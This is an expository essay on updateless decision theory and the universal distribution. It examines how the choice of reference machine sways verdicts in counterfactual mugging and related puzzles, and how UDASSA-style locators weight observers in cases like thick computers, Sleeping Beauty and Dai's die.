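AIXI can stay wrong because it never gathers the evidence that would correct it, whereas an updateless agent can have that evidence and still act on its initial weights. In McAllister's formalisation, the agent works out the best policy once, before it receives any input, and then only looks up what the policy prescribes. Its observations determine which entry it looks up but don't change the weights used to choose the policy. Some entries still depend on the machine far less than others.

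### When the other worlds cancel

Let o be the agent's complete record of what it has seen, and let π and ρ be two policies that differ only in what they prescribe for o. Let Δ(w) = u(w, π) − u(w, ρ), the amount by which π does better than ρ in world w. The updateless agent prefers π if the following sum is positive:

D = Σ m(w)·Δ(w), summed over all worlds w.

We can divide the worlds into those where the agent comes to have the record o under either policy, and all the others:

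D = Σ_o m(w)·Δ(w) + Σ_other m(w)·Δ(w).

Suppose the choice at o makes no difference in the other worlds. Then Δ(w) is zero in each of them, and the second sum vanishes however much weight those worlds have. If we divide what remains by m(o), the total weight of the worlds with record o, we get

D/m(o) = Σ_o [m(w)/m(o)]·Δ(w).

The fractions m(w)/m(o) are the weights that a conditioning agent would have after seeing o. Since m(o) is positive, dividing by it doesn't change the sign, so both agents choose the same action. *Towards a New Decision Theory* makes the same point about programs: the agent can ignore a program that never gives it the current input and doesn't depend on the agent's output, without setting that program's probability to zero and rescaling the rest.

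Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent sees all ten drawn, one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The agent wants the policy with the best average score over all 3,628,800 possible orders. The probability that the policy gives for the second draw after a red first ball affects the score only in the half of the orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those, so the best probability to state is 4/9. A Bayesian who had updated on the first ball would give the same answer.

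Evidence can therefore limit the machine's influence on such a choice. Suppose a dispenser releases balls that are each red or white. In one world, all of them are red. The rival hypothesis gives every pattern of colours equal weight, as a fair coin would, and some peculiar machine gives these patterns together 2^20 times the weight of the all-red world. After 20 red balls, the patterns that still match have the same total weight as the all-red world. After 30, the all-red world outweighs the matching patterns by 1,024 to 1. Patterns with a white ball among the first 30 keep their initial weight, but they don't affect the comparison between the agent's options, because its next choice changes nothing in them.

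The updateless agent also faces the Bayesian agent's difficulties. Evidence cannot distinguish between worlds that have produced the same observations so far, and an agent with a dogmatic prior may never try the action that would distinguish them.

### When they stay in the sum

If the choice at o does make a difference in other worlds, the second sum remains:

D/m(o) = Σ_o [m(w)/m(o)]·Δ(w) + Σ_other [m(w)/m(o)]·Δ(w).

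The last term compares worlds that match the agent's observations with worlds that those observations have ruled out. Further observations can't remove the ruled-out worlds from the comparison, because the agent still counts them even though it already knows it isn't in them. More evidence may even increase their weight relative to the matching worlds. A longer record can rule out more worlds but can't bring any back, so m(o) can only fall or stay the same.

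The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 provided that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent has just learned that the coin landed tails. Nesov adds that the deal is unique and that the agent will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn the agent a reputation or later reward.

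We can write this as two world programs, H for heads and T for tails. The policy of paying gains 10,000 in H and loses 100 in T, compared with refusing. The agent pays if

10,000·m(H) > 100·m(T),

which means that T must have less than 100 times the weight of H. The table rescales the two weights to add up to one.

| Machine | Weight of T relative to H | Expected value of paying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
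| equal weights | 1 | $4,950 | pay |
| favours T by 6 bits | 64 | about $55 | pay |
| favours T by 7 bits | 128 | about −$22 | refuse |

A conditioning agent refuses on all three machines. After it sees tails, paying loses $100 in every remaining world, so the relative weights of those worlds don't matter. The updateless agent's choice depends on the machine because it still counts H.

Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* extends the example by having Omega come back every week for another $100, always on the basis of the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after tails. By the hundredth payment the agent has lost $10,000 and received nothing, but the comparison for the next week is the same as for the first. The agent pays forever if its machine gives the two outcomes equal weight, and never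 pays if its machine favours T by seven bits. It cannot learn from anything it sees in the tails world which of these machines has the better weights.

### Evidence from before the toss

Evidence that both worlds share is a different matter. Suppose the agent has a long record h when Omega tosses the coin, and consider its policy for "h, then tails". This policy makes no difference in any world that doesn't begin with h, so all those worlds cancel. If Omega operates in the rest, the agent compares

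10,000·M(h, heads) with 100·M(h, tails).

The agent's choice depends only on the ratio between these two weights, which gives the odds a Solomonoff predictor would assign after seeing h. The agent refuses only if that predictor would give tails a probability above 100/101, or about 99%.

If h comes from a computable source with a long series of fair tosses, the convergence theorem applies. A forecast of 99% for a fair toss has a squared error of about 0.24. Switching to a machine with a 100-bit compiler constant raises the bound on total squared error by about 35, so it raises the bound on the expected number of such forecasts by about 144. Over many tosses, most muggings would get the same answer on either machine, although the theorem can't guarantee the answer for any particular toss.

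*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, part of a series on making updateless decisions tractable, gives a compatible rule for an agent whose beliefs change as it thinks. The agent should evaluate effects on other branches using the beliefs of its latest past self that did not yet know which branch would occur. In a mugging that follows a long shared history, that self already knows a lot about coins.

An updateless agent's choice depends most on the machine when two worlds differ from the start. If the worlds have different laws, or the agent's observations in them differ from the first one, no earlier self has shared evidence about both. The agent can then compare the worlds only by their initial weights, which come from the machine.

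### How large an advantage has to be

We can work out when an agent's preference between two policies, π and ρ, stays the same after a change of machine. Let G be the weighted gain from π in the worlds where π does better, and let L be the weighted loss in the worlds where ρ does better. On machine V, the agent prefers π if G/L is more than 1.

Switching to machine U can divide each weight in G by at most 2^c and multiply each weight in L by at most 2^(c'). On U, the ratio is therefore at least

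(G/L) / 2^(c + c').

So the verdict is certain to stay the same when the machine changes if G/L is greater than 2^(c + c'). This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since two particular machines may weight the relevant worlds similarly.

In the mugging with equal weights, G/L is 100, which is between 2^6 and 2^7. The table shows how much Omega would have to offer in return for the $100 so that larger shifts would not change the verdict.

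| Omega's offer | G/L | Shift in the odds at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2 | 1 bit |
| $10,000 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| $1 trillion | 10^10 | 33 bits |
| $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output | 10^12 | 40 bits |
| $1.6 × 10^62 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 200 bits |

The last row corresponds to two compiler constants of 100 bits each. No realistic difference in stakes is enough to pass the test by itself. A verdict could still pass if the worlds where π gains were over 200 bits simpler than the worlds where it loses, or if π lost in no world.

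Choices that don't involve a superhuman predictor can have an even smaller margin. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page, gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off, but being known to carry out threats may deter him from stealing. Suppose Alice loses 10 units from a theft and another 50 if she retaliates, and the worlds where the threat deters Bob have ten times the weight of those where he steals regardless. Then G is 10 × 10 = 100 and L is 1 × 50 = 50. The ratio is 2, so a shift of more than one bit can reverse the choice.

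The same test applies to choices where the other worlds cancel, but there the ratio G/L can grow. In the dispenser example, suppose the all-red world starts with the same weight as all the random patterns together, and the agent can bet on red at even stakes. Each further red ball halves the weight of the patterns in which the bet loses, while the all-red world keeps its weight. After 200 red balls, G/L exceeds 2^200, and the agent should bet on red on every machine within 100 bits in each direction. The ratio cannot grow this way for the agent that Omega has asked for $100, because H and T diverged before the agent made its observations.

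If we allow every universal machine, evidence doesn't make the agent's choice independent of the machine in either case. We can build any world where ρ does better into a machine as program 0, and put k extra bits, beginning with a 1, in front of every ordinary program. That world then has a weight of at least 1/2, while the contribution of ordinary programs shrinks by a factor of 2^k. If utilities are bounded, a large enough k makes the agent choose ρ.

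### Omega's rivals

The usual calculation also assumes that no other world rewards the agent for refusing. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a participant introduced No-mega, which never asks for anything and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would not have paid Omega.

Let N be the weight of No-mega's world, and let H and T have equal weights again. Paying now gains 10,000 in H, loses 100 in T and loses 10,000 in No-mega's world, so the agent should pay only if N is less than 0.99 times the weight of H. The agent pays if No-mega's program is one bit longer than the heads program but refuses if the two are the same length, so the margin is now less than one bit, down from seven.

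Some participants objected that Omega is standing in front of the agent while No-mega is only a possibility. This objection would work for an agent that updates, but *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* poses a dilemma for applying it to an updateless agent. If meeting Omega changes the agent's weights, it is unclear why seeing the coin land tails should not change them too. If meeting Omega doesn't change them, the relevant policy is the one that was best before the agent had heard of Omega. A participant there replied that thought experiments normally specify the prior, whereas a real agent would have a broad one, such as the universal prior, and would pay because muggers are more likely than anti-muggers.

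This reply has some force on a natural machine. No-mega has to reason about Omega's offer, so a program for No-mega's world must describe that offer and add something more. If the addition takes 100 bits, No-mega's world gets 2^100 times less weight, and its influence on the choice is negligible. But an advantage of 2^100 is far below the 2^200 needed to guarantee that the choice stays the same under a change of machine with two 100-bit compiler constants.

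Demski describes a more troublesome rival, Lizard World. Its inhabitants value updating for its own sake, and they reward an agent in their world if its policy would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. An updateless agent on Earth that gives Lizard World enough weight will refuse them too, even if it is certain that it is on Earth. Demski warns that with a broad prior, many such worlds could determine what the agent does.

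A world that rewards one particular reaction to a long record must contain that record, which makes its program longer. The lizards can avoid this extra length by rewarding a general habit that applies on Earth and in many other worlds. In the discussion under the essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski notes a possible limit on this strategy. If utilities are bounded, spreading a reward over behaviour in many worlds leaves less of it for behaviour on Earth. This limit might not apply if the lizards reward only agents that refuse in all of the worlds.

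Another participant expected little trouble, because for every world that rewards an action there should be one that penalises it. Demski accepted that the original warning was too strong but doubted that everything would cancel. How well these worlds cancel depends on the machine. Their programs should roughly balance in an ordinary programming language, but a universal machine can make either program much shorter than the other.

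### Neighbours with opinions

In an example from the same discussion, changing only the utilities makes a choice that didn't depend on the machine at all depend on it extremely. An agent can fill a universe with rainbows or with puppies. It gives equal weight to a world where only rainbows are valuable and a world where only puppies are, and it will observe which one it is in. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 in the first world. Filling one with puppies is worth 90 in the second, because puppies are harder to produce in quantity.

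Now suppose each world's values also cover what happens in the other one, so that rainbows in the puppy world count as much by the rainbow world's values as rainbows at home. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors". The average values of the four policies are as follows:

| Policy | Values cover only the home world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
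| always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| make what the observed world values | 95 | 95 |
| make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the agent does best on every machine by making what the observed world values, because its choice doesn't affect the other world. In the last column, it makes rainbows everywhere, even after seeing that it is in the puppy world. If another machine gives the puppy world more than 10/9 of the rainbow world's weight, a shift of about 0.15 bits, the agent makes puppies everywhere instead.

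One participant doubted that a nosy hypothesis makes sense, asking why anyone would value paperclips in a world where they value staples. Demski answered that a utility function might assign value to mathematical facts, including facts about what other computations do. Such a function is well defined, whether or not anyone would endorse it, and a measure over all computations provides no special reason to exclude the other worlds from it.

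### Deciding with a set of machines

An agent that cannot justify choosing a single machine could try using several. Economists and philosophers have studied decisions with sets of priors, mainly to model people who don't know the relevant probabilities. We can apply their decision rules by rescaling each machine's weights to add up to one, which gives one prior per machine.

The most cautious rule is unanimity, under which the agent prefers π to ρ only if π ranks above ρ under every machine in the set. *Updating Under Imprecise Information* (Lin and Payró, 2024) uses a limited form of this idea. Its agent sees a signal that could have come from several information sources. If an uncertain action is more likely to be better than a guaranteed payoff according to every source, the agent must prefer the uncertain action. Lin and Payró show that, for an agent with multiple priors, this requirement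 characterises a generalisation of Bayesian updating.

Requiring unanimity settles the mugging if the set of machines is small enough. Suppose we choose a central machine that gives H and T equal weight, and admit only machines whose two compiler constants relative to it add up to at most six bits. Each machine then gives T at most 2^6 = 64 times the weight of H. This is less than the advantage of 100, so paying is better under every machine in the set. At seven bits the bound rises to 128, and we lose this guarantee. If any machine in the set gives T more than 100 times the weight of H, refusing is better under that machine, while paying is still better under the central one. Unanimity then selects neither policy, and the agent needs some other way to choose.

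Two policies almost never rank the same way under every universal machine. As the construction with program 0 showed, a machine can give nearly all the weight to any world where ρ does better, so another policy beats ρ under every machine only if there is no such world. In the setting of Leike and Hutter, there always is such a world, because every policy is Pareto optimal.

A worst-case rule always produces a ranking. In the multiple-priors model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, an agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set of priors. With machines, it would choose the policy π that maximises

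min Σ m_U(w)·u(w, π), where the minimum is over all machines U in the set.

If the machines in the set favour T by at most six bits, paying is worth at least $55 on every machine, and the agent pays. Adding a machine that favours T by seven bits makes the worst case for paying a loss of $22, and the agent refuses.

If the rule takes the worst case over all universal machines, the weights don't affect how it ranks policies. For any policy, some machine gives nearly all the weight to the world where that policy does worst, so the rule compares policies only by their worst worlds. The agent therefore refuses Omega's deal, however much Omega offers.

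Another drawback of the worst-case rule is that it can undo the cancellation that protected ordinary choices. Suppose there is no predictor, the set contains only two machines, A and B, and the agent will see either a red light or a white one. The chance of red is 0.9 by A's weights and 0.1 by B's. If the light is white, the agent gets 10 whatever it does. If it is red, the agent can take a safe 4 or a gamble worth 6 by A's weights and 0 by B's.

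An agent that sees red, conditions both priors on it and then looks at the worst case will compare 4 with 0 and take the safe option. Before seeing the light, the same rule favours the gamble:

| Plan after red | Value by A's weights | Value by B's weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe option | 4.6 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| gamble | 6.4 | 9.0 | 6.4 |

The agent would therefore want to stop its later self from choosing freely. Infra-Bayesian theory, which Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop, has an update rule that avoids this conflict. As *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains, the agent keeps two extra numbers for each prior in its set: λ, the probability of reaching its present situation, and b, the expected utility from the cases where it does not reach it. It then judges an action by the worst value of

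λ·(expected utility from here on) + b.

In the example, machine A has λ = 0.9 and b = 1, while machine B has λ = 0.1 and b = 9. These values reproduce the table, so the agent gambles after red, as it had planned.

With a single prior, λ and b would make no difference here, because multiplying the values of all the options by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change their order. With a set of priors, the agent avoids relying on one machine, but λ and b help determine which machine gives the worst case. What the agent would have received after a white light therefore affects what it does after a red one, even though that choice has no effect on the worlds it has ruled out.

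Restricting the set makes definite answers possible, but someone has to choose a central machine and a distance from it, and increasing that distance from six bits to seven can change the verdict on Omega. In Lin and Payró's model, the possible information sources are given as part of the problem, whereas no list of acceptable machines is given. People might agree more easily on a rough class of machines than on a single one, but realistic emulators are much longer than six bits, so a class that covers ordinary programming languages would probably be too broad to guarantee an answer to the mugging.

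Demski considers replacing fixed weights with a bargain between hypotheses, an idea credited to Scott Garrabrant and a writer known as Diffractor. One method, Nash bargaining, picks the policy that maximises the product of each hypothesis's gain over having no agreement. Doubling one hypothesis's weight doubles its factor in the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The constant factors introduced by changing the machine would therefore not affect the choice of policy.

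This is attractive, but it isn't yet a decision theory for all computations. In the mugging, the party representing the tails world gains nothing by paying, so it has no reason to agree unless the payment is part of a larger bargain. With infinitely many worlds, a product that gives every party equal bargaining power is not generally well defined. Unequal powers would avoid this problem, but we would have to choose them, and program length is again the obvious basis for the choice.

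### The intended behaviour

Dai objected in the discussion of Demski's essay that these problems are not limited to updateless agents. A Bayesian who gives a high prior to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples will avoid apples for life. Dai suggested that good priors would give both the god and the lizards little weight, and that working out what makes a prior good is a philosophical problem.

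Demski agreed that the apple god is a problem for everyone but thought that updateless agents have it "significantly worse", since they face the lizards as well. The cases differ because the apple god is supposed to exist in the world the believer observes, so any hypothesis about that god that makes wrong predictions will lose weight. The Lizard World hypothesis doesn't predict what anyone on Earth will see. Evidence can't reduce its influence on an updateless agent's choice, because the agent already accepts that it isn't in Lizard World.

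Every Bayesian depends on a prior, but evidence usually weakens that dependence. Once an updateless agent observes different things in two worlds, evidence no longer helps it correct their relative weights. If its choice of machine gives them bad relative weights, it will act on those weights for as long as its choices affect both worlds.

A defender can reply that the agent should behave this way. An imagined critic in Demski's essay argues that an updateless agent gives up value in the world it observes only for a good reason, which is that it expects to gain more in other worlds. A rule that makes it ignore those worlds would forfeit the gains. And before the toss, an agent that knew it would later update would want to change its own program so that it would pay.

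Demski answers that a reason drawn from the prior is good only if the prior deserves trust. This condition is easy to miss in decision problems because they stipulate that the coin is fair. There is also no proof that an updateless agent would keep its own decision procedure if it could rewrite it. An agent that noticed the nonsense in its broad prior might prefer a procedure that learns.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that an updateless policy is best only with respect to the prior, which reflects uncertainty the agent no longer has once it knows the facts. Saying that the later agent should follow the policy because it is best therefore assumes what the updateless side needs to prove. DiGiovanni accepts that an agent may have reason to make itself updateless beforehand. This supports commitments by an agent that endorses its weights at the time, but gives little support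 to obeying weights that came from an arbitrary machine before the agent had any views.

One compromise is Demski's Eventual Learning. At each step, the agent chooses the best policy under a prior updated on its observations up to some earlier step, and that earlier step advances without limit. Suppose the agent in the weekly mugging lags a hundred weeks behind and starts with equal weights on heads and tails. It pays Omega for about the first hundred weeks, then treats tails as settled and stops. It loses about $10,000 in the tails world and would have gained about $1 million in the heads world. The agent also eventually rules out Lizard World using old evidence, however short the lizards' program is.

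The compromise limits how long a bad machine can mislead the agent, but the lag is arbitrary, and judged by its initial weights, the agent still loses by stopping. Demski doesn't fully endorse the compromise as a requirement of rationality. A participant in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that no general solution exists, because an agent that updates can lose the strategic advantages of not updating, and one that doesn't update may be stuck with its prior forever. An agent may update in some problems and not in others, but for each fact it must either update or not.

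Demski also gives a reason to treat the choice of prior differently from a coin toss. Suppose we have narrowed our own prior down to two candidates and want to build an agent that acts on the right one. If we give it an even mixture of the two and make it updateless, it may keep sacrificing value for the sake of worlds we would dismiss, even after it learns which candidate is ours. We would want it to update on what it learned. The argument also applies to two candidate reference machines. A mixture of their priors is itself the prior of some universal machine, so an agent that never updates will keep the mixture as its prior, whatever it later learns about which machine we would accept.

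According to one of the people who first formulated open-minded updatelessness, the original idea was to let an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how priors should be set. Such an agent could pay Omega after seeing tails and still replace its reference machine if it found a good argument for another one. The coin landing tails would not be such an argument, because it has no bearing on how much weight the heads world should have had.

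## Weighing an agent's instances inside a computation

One world may contain many people, or many copies of one person. An agent that cares about them has to combine what happens to each of them into a single utility for the world. It can't simply count heads if there are infinitely many, and it is not always clear how many there are. One proposal is to weight each instance by the length ℓ(i) of its locator, the program that finds it in the computed world:

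u(w, π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(i))·v(i, π), summed over all instances i in world w,

where v(i, π) is how well instance i fares under policy π. The reference machine already determined the weight of the world, and here it also determines how much each instance counts within it.

### A world and a locator

This way of weighing observers began on Dai's mailing list. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the idea, the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. The name stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", and Finney (2005) explains the two parts in *UD + ASSA*. The universal distribution assigns weights to patterns, and some of these patterns are observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain a noticeable change. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should think of your present observer-moment as a random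 draw from all observer-moments, in which a moment with twice the weight is twice as likely to be yours.

A program that listed the contents of a human mind directly would be enormous. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, puts the brain's memory capacity at a petabyte or more, which is about 10^16 bits. Finney suspected that most of an observer's weight comes from much shorter programs with two parts. The first part, q, generates a universe in which observers evolve, and the second part, s, is the locator. Together they contribute

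2^(−ℓ(q) − ℓ(s))

to the observer's weight.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses the same two parts, a program and a locator, to compare physical theories. Among the pairs that reproduce everything an observer has seen, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length. Without the locator, the winner would be a very short program such as one that writes out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one long row. This row contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe (if that record is finite). But the program predicts nothing, because a locator for our universe would have to contain the whole record.

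In an ordinary universe, locators can be short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so a star's number in a list takes about 75 bits. Picking out one of eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking out one of seven billion people takes 33. The total is 111 bits, compared with perhaps 160,000 for a straightforward program for the known laws of physics. The 111 bits don't include the instructions for recognising a star, a planet or a person. Those instructions could be much longer than the numbers, and their length depends on the machine.

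For two observers in the same universe, the length of q cancels out of the odds, so only the locators matter. Each extra bit in a locator halves the observer's weight. The weights can therefore have a finite total even in an infinite universe, because the number of short locators is limited. But this also gives more weight to people who happen to be near something easy to describe. Participants in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007) considered an arrow that points at you and makes you easier for a search program to find. Dai, who no longer supported the proposal, replied that it might give you a reason to want such an arrow, but not necessarily to spend resources on one, because the resources might do more good elsewhere and it wasn't clear how much weight the arrow would add.

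### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano's main example is a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person. Someone could divide it down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick, and both would keep running the simulation. If the thick computer counts for as much as the two thin ones together, some simulations of a person count for more than others that are exactly alike. If it counts for less, dividing it creates something of moral importance, and we have to say when this happens, even if each layer could already run alone before the division, or if the layers separate and then synchronise every second.

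Christiano concluded that the thick computer gets twice the weight of a thin one. Suppose a locator is a plain set of coordinates for the matter that runs the simulation. If k bits can locate a thin computer, k bits can also locate either layer of the thick one. The thick computer therefore has two k-bit locators, with a total weight of 2·2^(−k). Dividing it into its two layers leaves the total weight unchanged, because the same two locators then point to two separate computers.

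Finney's account of measure in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* has a similar consequence. An observer-moment's weight depends on the weight of its universe and on the fraction of the universe's resources it uses. Finney inferred that if minds could be made much smaller or faster, we should be surprised to find ourselves among them, unless there were enough of them to make up for the lower weight of each.

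But a locator can also be a program that finds an object once and then follows it. The *UDASSA* page suggests that this may be a shorter way to specify a whole life than locating each moment separately. A program that follows the thick computer as a single object doesn't need to specify its layers. If one layer wears away, the program still works almost unchanged. If the computer splits, the program needs one more bit to choose which half to follow.

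The table sets the weight of one thin layer to 1 for coordinates, and the weight of the original computer to 1 for tracking.

| What happens to the thick computer | Weight with coordinates | Weight with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 1 |
| it loses a layer | 1 | 1 |
| it splits into two thin computers | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Both methods keep the total the same when the computer splits, which is the result Christiano wanted. They give different results when the computer loses a layer. Dai asked whether a simulated person would be indifferent between moving to a thin computer and a coin toss that might end the simulation. With coordinates, each option halves the person's expected weight, although the person wouldn't notice the move.

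### One bit against two hundred

The universal distribution adds up the weights of all programs, so we don't choose between the two kinds of locator directly. The result depends on which kind is shorter on the reference machine. Suppose mind A runs on a thick computer, a different mind, B, runs on a thin one, and they are otherwise equally easy to find.

| Length of the locators | Weight of A relative to B |
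|---|---|
| coordinates are 10 bits shorter | 1.999 |
| both are the same length | 1.5 |
| tracking programs are 10 bits shorter | 1.001 |

An agent that can give either three units of good to A or five to B should help A in the first case and B in the other two. A machine with a short built-in command for reading the matter at an address would favour coordinates, while one with a short command for following an object would favour tracking.

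A ratio of two to one is a difference of one bit, whereas two compiler constants of 100 bits each allow the odds to shift by 200 bits. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't determine whether a thick computer counts double, or even a million times as much, which is only about 20 bits.

The same problem arises with Sleeping Beauty, a standard puzzle about self-location. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between awakenings. The puzzle is what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes. The *UDASSA* page reaches both of the usual answers. If the three awakenings have locators of equal length, each has probability 1/3, so the probability of heads is 1/3. But a code might use its first bit for the coin and need a second bit only after tails. The locators are then 1, 00 and 01,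 with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

With large populations, a few bits can change the answer much more. Nick Bostrom argued that if simulated people will far outnumber real ones, we are probably simulated. If there are 1,000 simulated people for every real one, a head count gives a probability of 99.9%. Leuenberger multiplies the number in each group by its average weight, which depends on how hard it is to extract a mind from that kind of hardware. If simulated people's locators are 10 bits longer, the probability falls to 49%, and if they are 20 bits longer, it falls to 0.1%. Leuenberger expects brains and computers to differ by more than a few bits, and so rejects Bostrom's argument as it stands. But nobody has measured these lengths, and a different universal machine could reverse the difference.

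Leuenberger also concludes that if engineers could build hardware on which minds had extremely low weight, people could exploit those minds without having to treat them as equals. This conclusion depends on the same lengths, because on a universal Turing machine with a short command for locating that hardware, the same minds could have more weight than ours.

### Dai's die

In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) argued that a decision need not depend on an agent's own weight. In his example, a mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and you now exist only as a simulation and cannot escape. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and asks you to guess whether it shows 0. If you are right, your spouse and children will receive financial support. But if the die shows 0, the scientist makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. All the copies are identical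 and deterministic, so they give the same answer.

Imagine ten equally weighted universes, one for each result. The universe with 0 contains 91 of the 100 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each. By self-selection, the probability of 0 is 0.91, but Dai would still guess "not 0".

| Guess | Universes in which the family gets support | Copies that guess correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 91 |
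| not 0 | 9 | 9 |

Dai cares about the family, and the number of copies doesn't affect what the family receives, so only the middle column matters. Dai suggests that self-selection seems natural because nobody has yet been able to copy minds. Without copying, the weight of your own observer-moment rises and falls with the weights of the outcomes you affect, so you can use either to guide your actions.

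Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, pointed out that the example duplicates you but not your family. The problem would be different if the scientist duplicated the family too, or if the prize were something that each copy enjoyed. If every copy gets a pleasant hour for a correct guess, and you value all those hours equally, you should guess 0, for a total of 91 hours instead of 9.

Finney objected that people would bet against 0 even if the copies had lived apart for days and become 91 different people. It then seems compelling that you belong to the larger group, yet you would still ignore this when betting for your family. So people ignoring the probability of 0.91 doesn't show that it is wrong. Dai answered that if we end up ignoring the probability, we don't need it, since we can always choose correctly by considering the weights of outcomes.

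Commenters on *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* made the related reply that the two quantities are compatible. You can give 0 a probability of 0.91 and still bet correctly if you remember that the family gets only one payment per universe. If the die shows 0, each of the 91 copies gets 1/91 of that payment. Guessing 0 is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 of a payment, and guessing "not 0" is worth 0.09, the same nine-to-one advantage that counting universes gives. Dai's example shows that a decision theory can do without the probability of being a particular copy, but it leaves open whether such a probability exists.

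The figure of 0.91 also depends on the locators. One commenter expected 0.1 instead, because specifying which duplicate you are takes another log₂ 90 bits, or about 6.5. If every copy in the universe with 0 needs about this many extra bits, the 91 copies together have no more weight than the single copy in each of the other universes. The best bet for the family is the same either way, because it depends on the weights of the universes and not on how easily a program could find you in them.

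Dai's approach has the advantage of removing the agent's own locators from the decision. But an agent that cares about many other people still has to decide how much weight to give each of them, and if it uses locators to do this, its decisions will again depend on the choice of machine.

### Rooms with short numbers

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned the proposal's assumption that the shortest program for an observer consists of a universe followed by a separate locator. A shorter program might use some of its bits for both purposes. For example, it could also use the code for the laws of physics as an address, so that locating an observer at that address would take exceptionally few extra bits.

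Even if the two parts are separate, the weights can be hard to accept. Carlsmith imagines a million identical people in numbered white rooms, and a locator that gives the room number in binary. Each extra digit divides a person's weight by three. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010), so the person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the person in room 10. This is a strange view about who you are likely to be, and as an ethical view it looks like prejudice, since the two people would suffer in the same way.

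These weights can lead you to accept a bet that is certain to lose money. Suppose you will wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other awakening. Because 2 is 10 in binary, room 1 has three times the weight of room 2, so you think there is a 75% chance that you are in room 1. At each awakening, someone offers you a bet that pays you $30 if you are in room 1 and costs you $70 if you are in room 2. The expected gain is 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5, so you accept. But you accept in both rooms, so you always win $30 and lose $70, for a total loss of $40.

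Defenders could reply that the shortest locator surely won't use room numbers. Carlsmith agrees, but doubts that anyone knows what it will use. In another of his cases, ten people are in rooms numbered with primes from left to right, and their hats get larger from right to left. Every second hat has a pigeon on it, singing a Britney Spears song. The person with the shortest locator might be the one with the smallest prime, the largest hat or the least popular song. We could admit our ignorance and give all ten the same weight, but then the universal distribution would play no part in setting the weights.

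Carlsmith acknowledges one strong argument for unequal weights. Infinitely many people, like infinitely many worlds, cannot all have equal weights, so some must get less than others. This justifies some inequality, but not a factor of 27 between two people in a finite row of rooms, and it doesn't determine who should get less.

### What experience cannot correct

Christiano acknowledged that the proposal relies on an arbitrary choice of how to measure complexity. This is a serious weakness, because the proposal was meant to determine how much a thick computer counts compared with a thin one. We can get almost any answer by choosing a suitable universal machine, so we would first have to decide which machine is right.

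LessWrong's *UDASSA* describes a guarantee similar to the one for prediction, in which the likelihood ratio between this sampling assumption and any other is bounded by a value that depends only on the other's complexity. If stating that thickness doesn't matter takes 20 bits, for example, the bound is a factor of about a million. A forecaster can recover from a factor of that size because evidence builds up. But if someone copies you into a thick computer and a thin one, and each copy then learns which computer it is in, an onlooker learns nothing about the correct weights from their reports, because both copies exist whatever those weights are. The copy in the thick computer has some reason to think that thickness matters, while the other has some reason to think that it doesn't.

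Leuenberger accepts that no experiment can test such theories, apart from the single observation of one's present state of mind, and suggests that a universal mixture of them may therefore be the ultimate theory of its kind. But this mixture also depends on the reference machine. Leuenberger proposes that people fix the unknown constants by agreeing on one specific mechanism, perhaps one that generates networks instead of strings. Everyone would then get the same numbers, but those numbers would depend on which mechanism they had agreed on. People could not choose a machine for weighting thick and thin computers correctly unless they already knew the correct weights.

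## Attempts to single out one machine

If changing the machine can reverse a decision, we need a reason to choose one machine over another. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, posed this challenge to anyone who wants the universal distribution to be an objective measure. They would have to justify one machine as "uniquely suitable," and Dai wrote, "We don't even know what that justification might look like."

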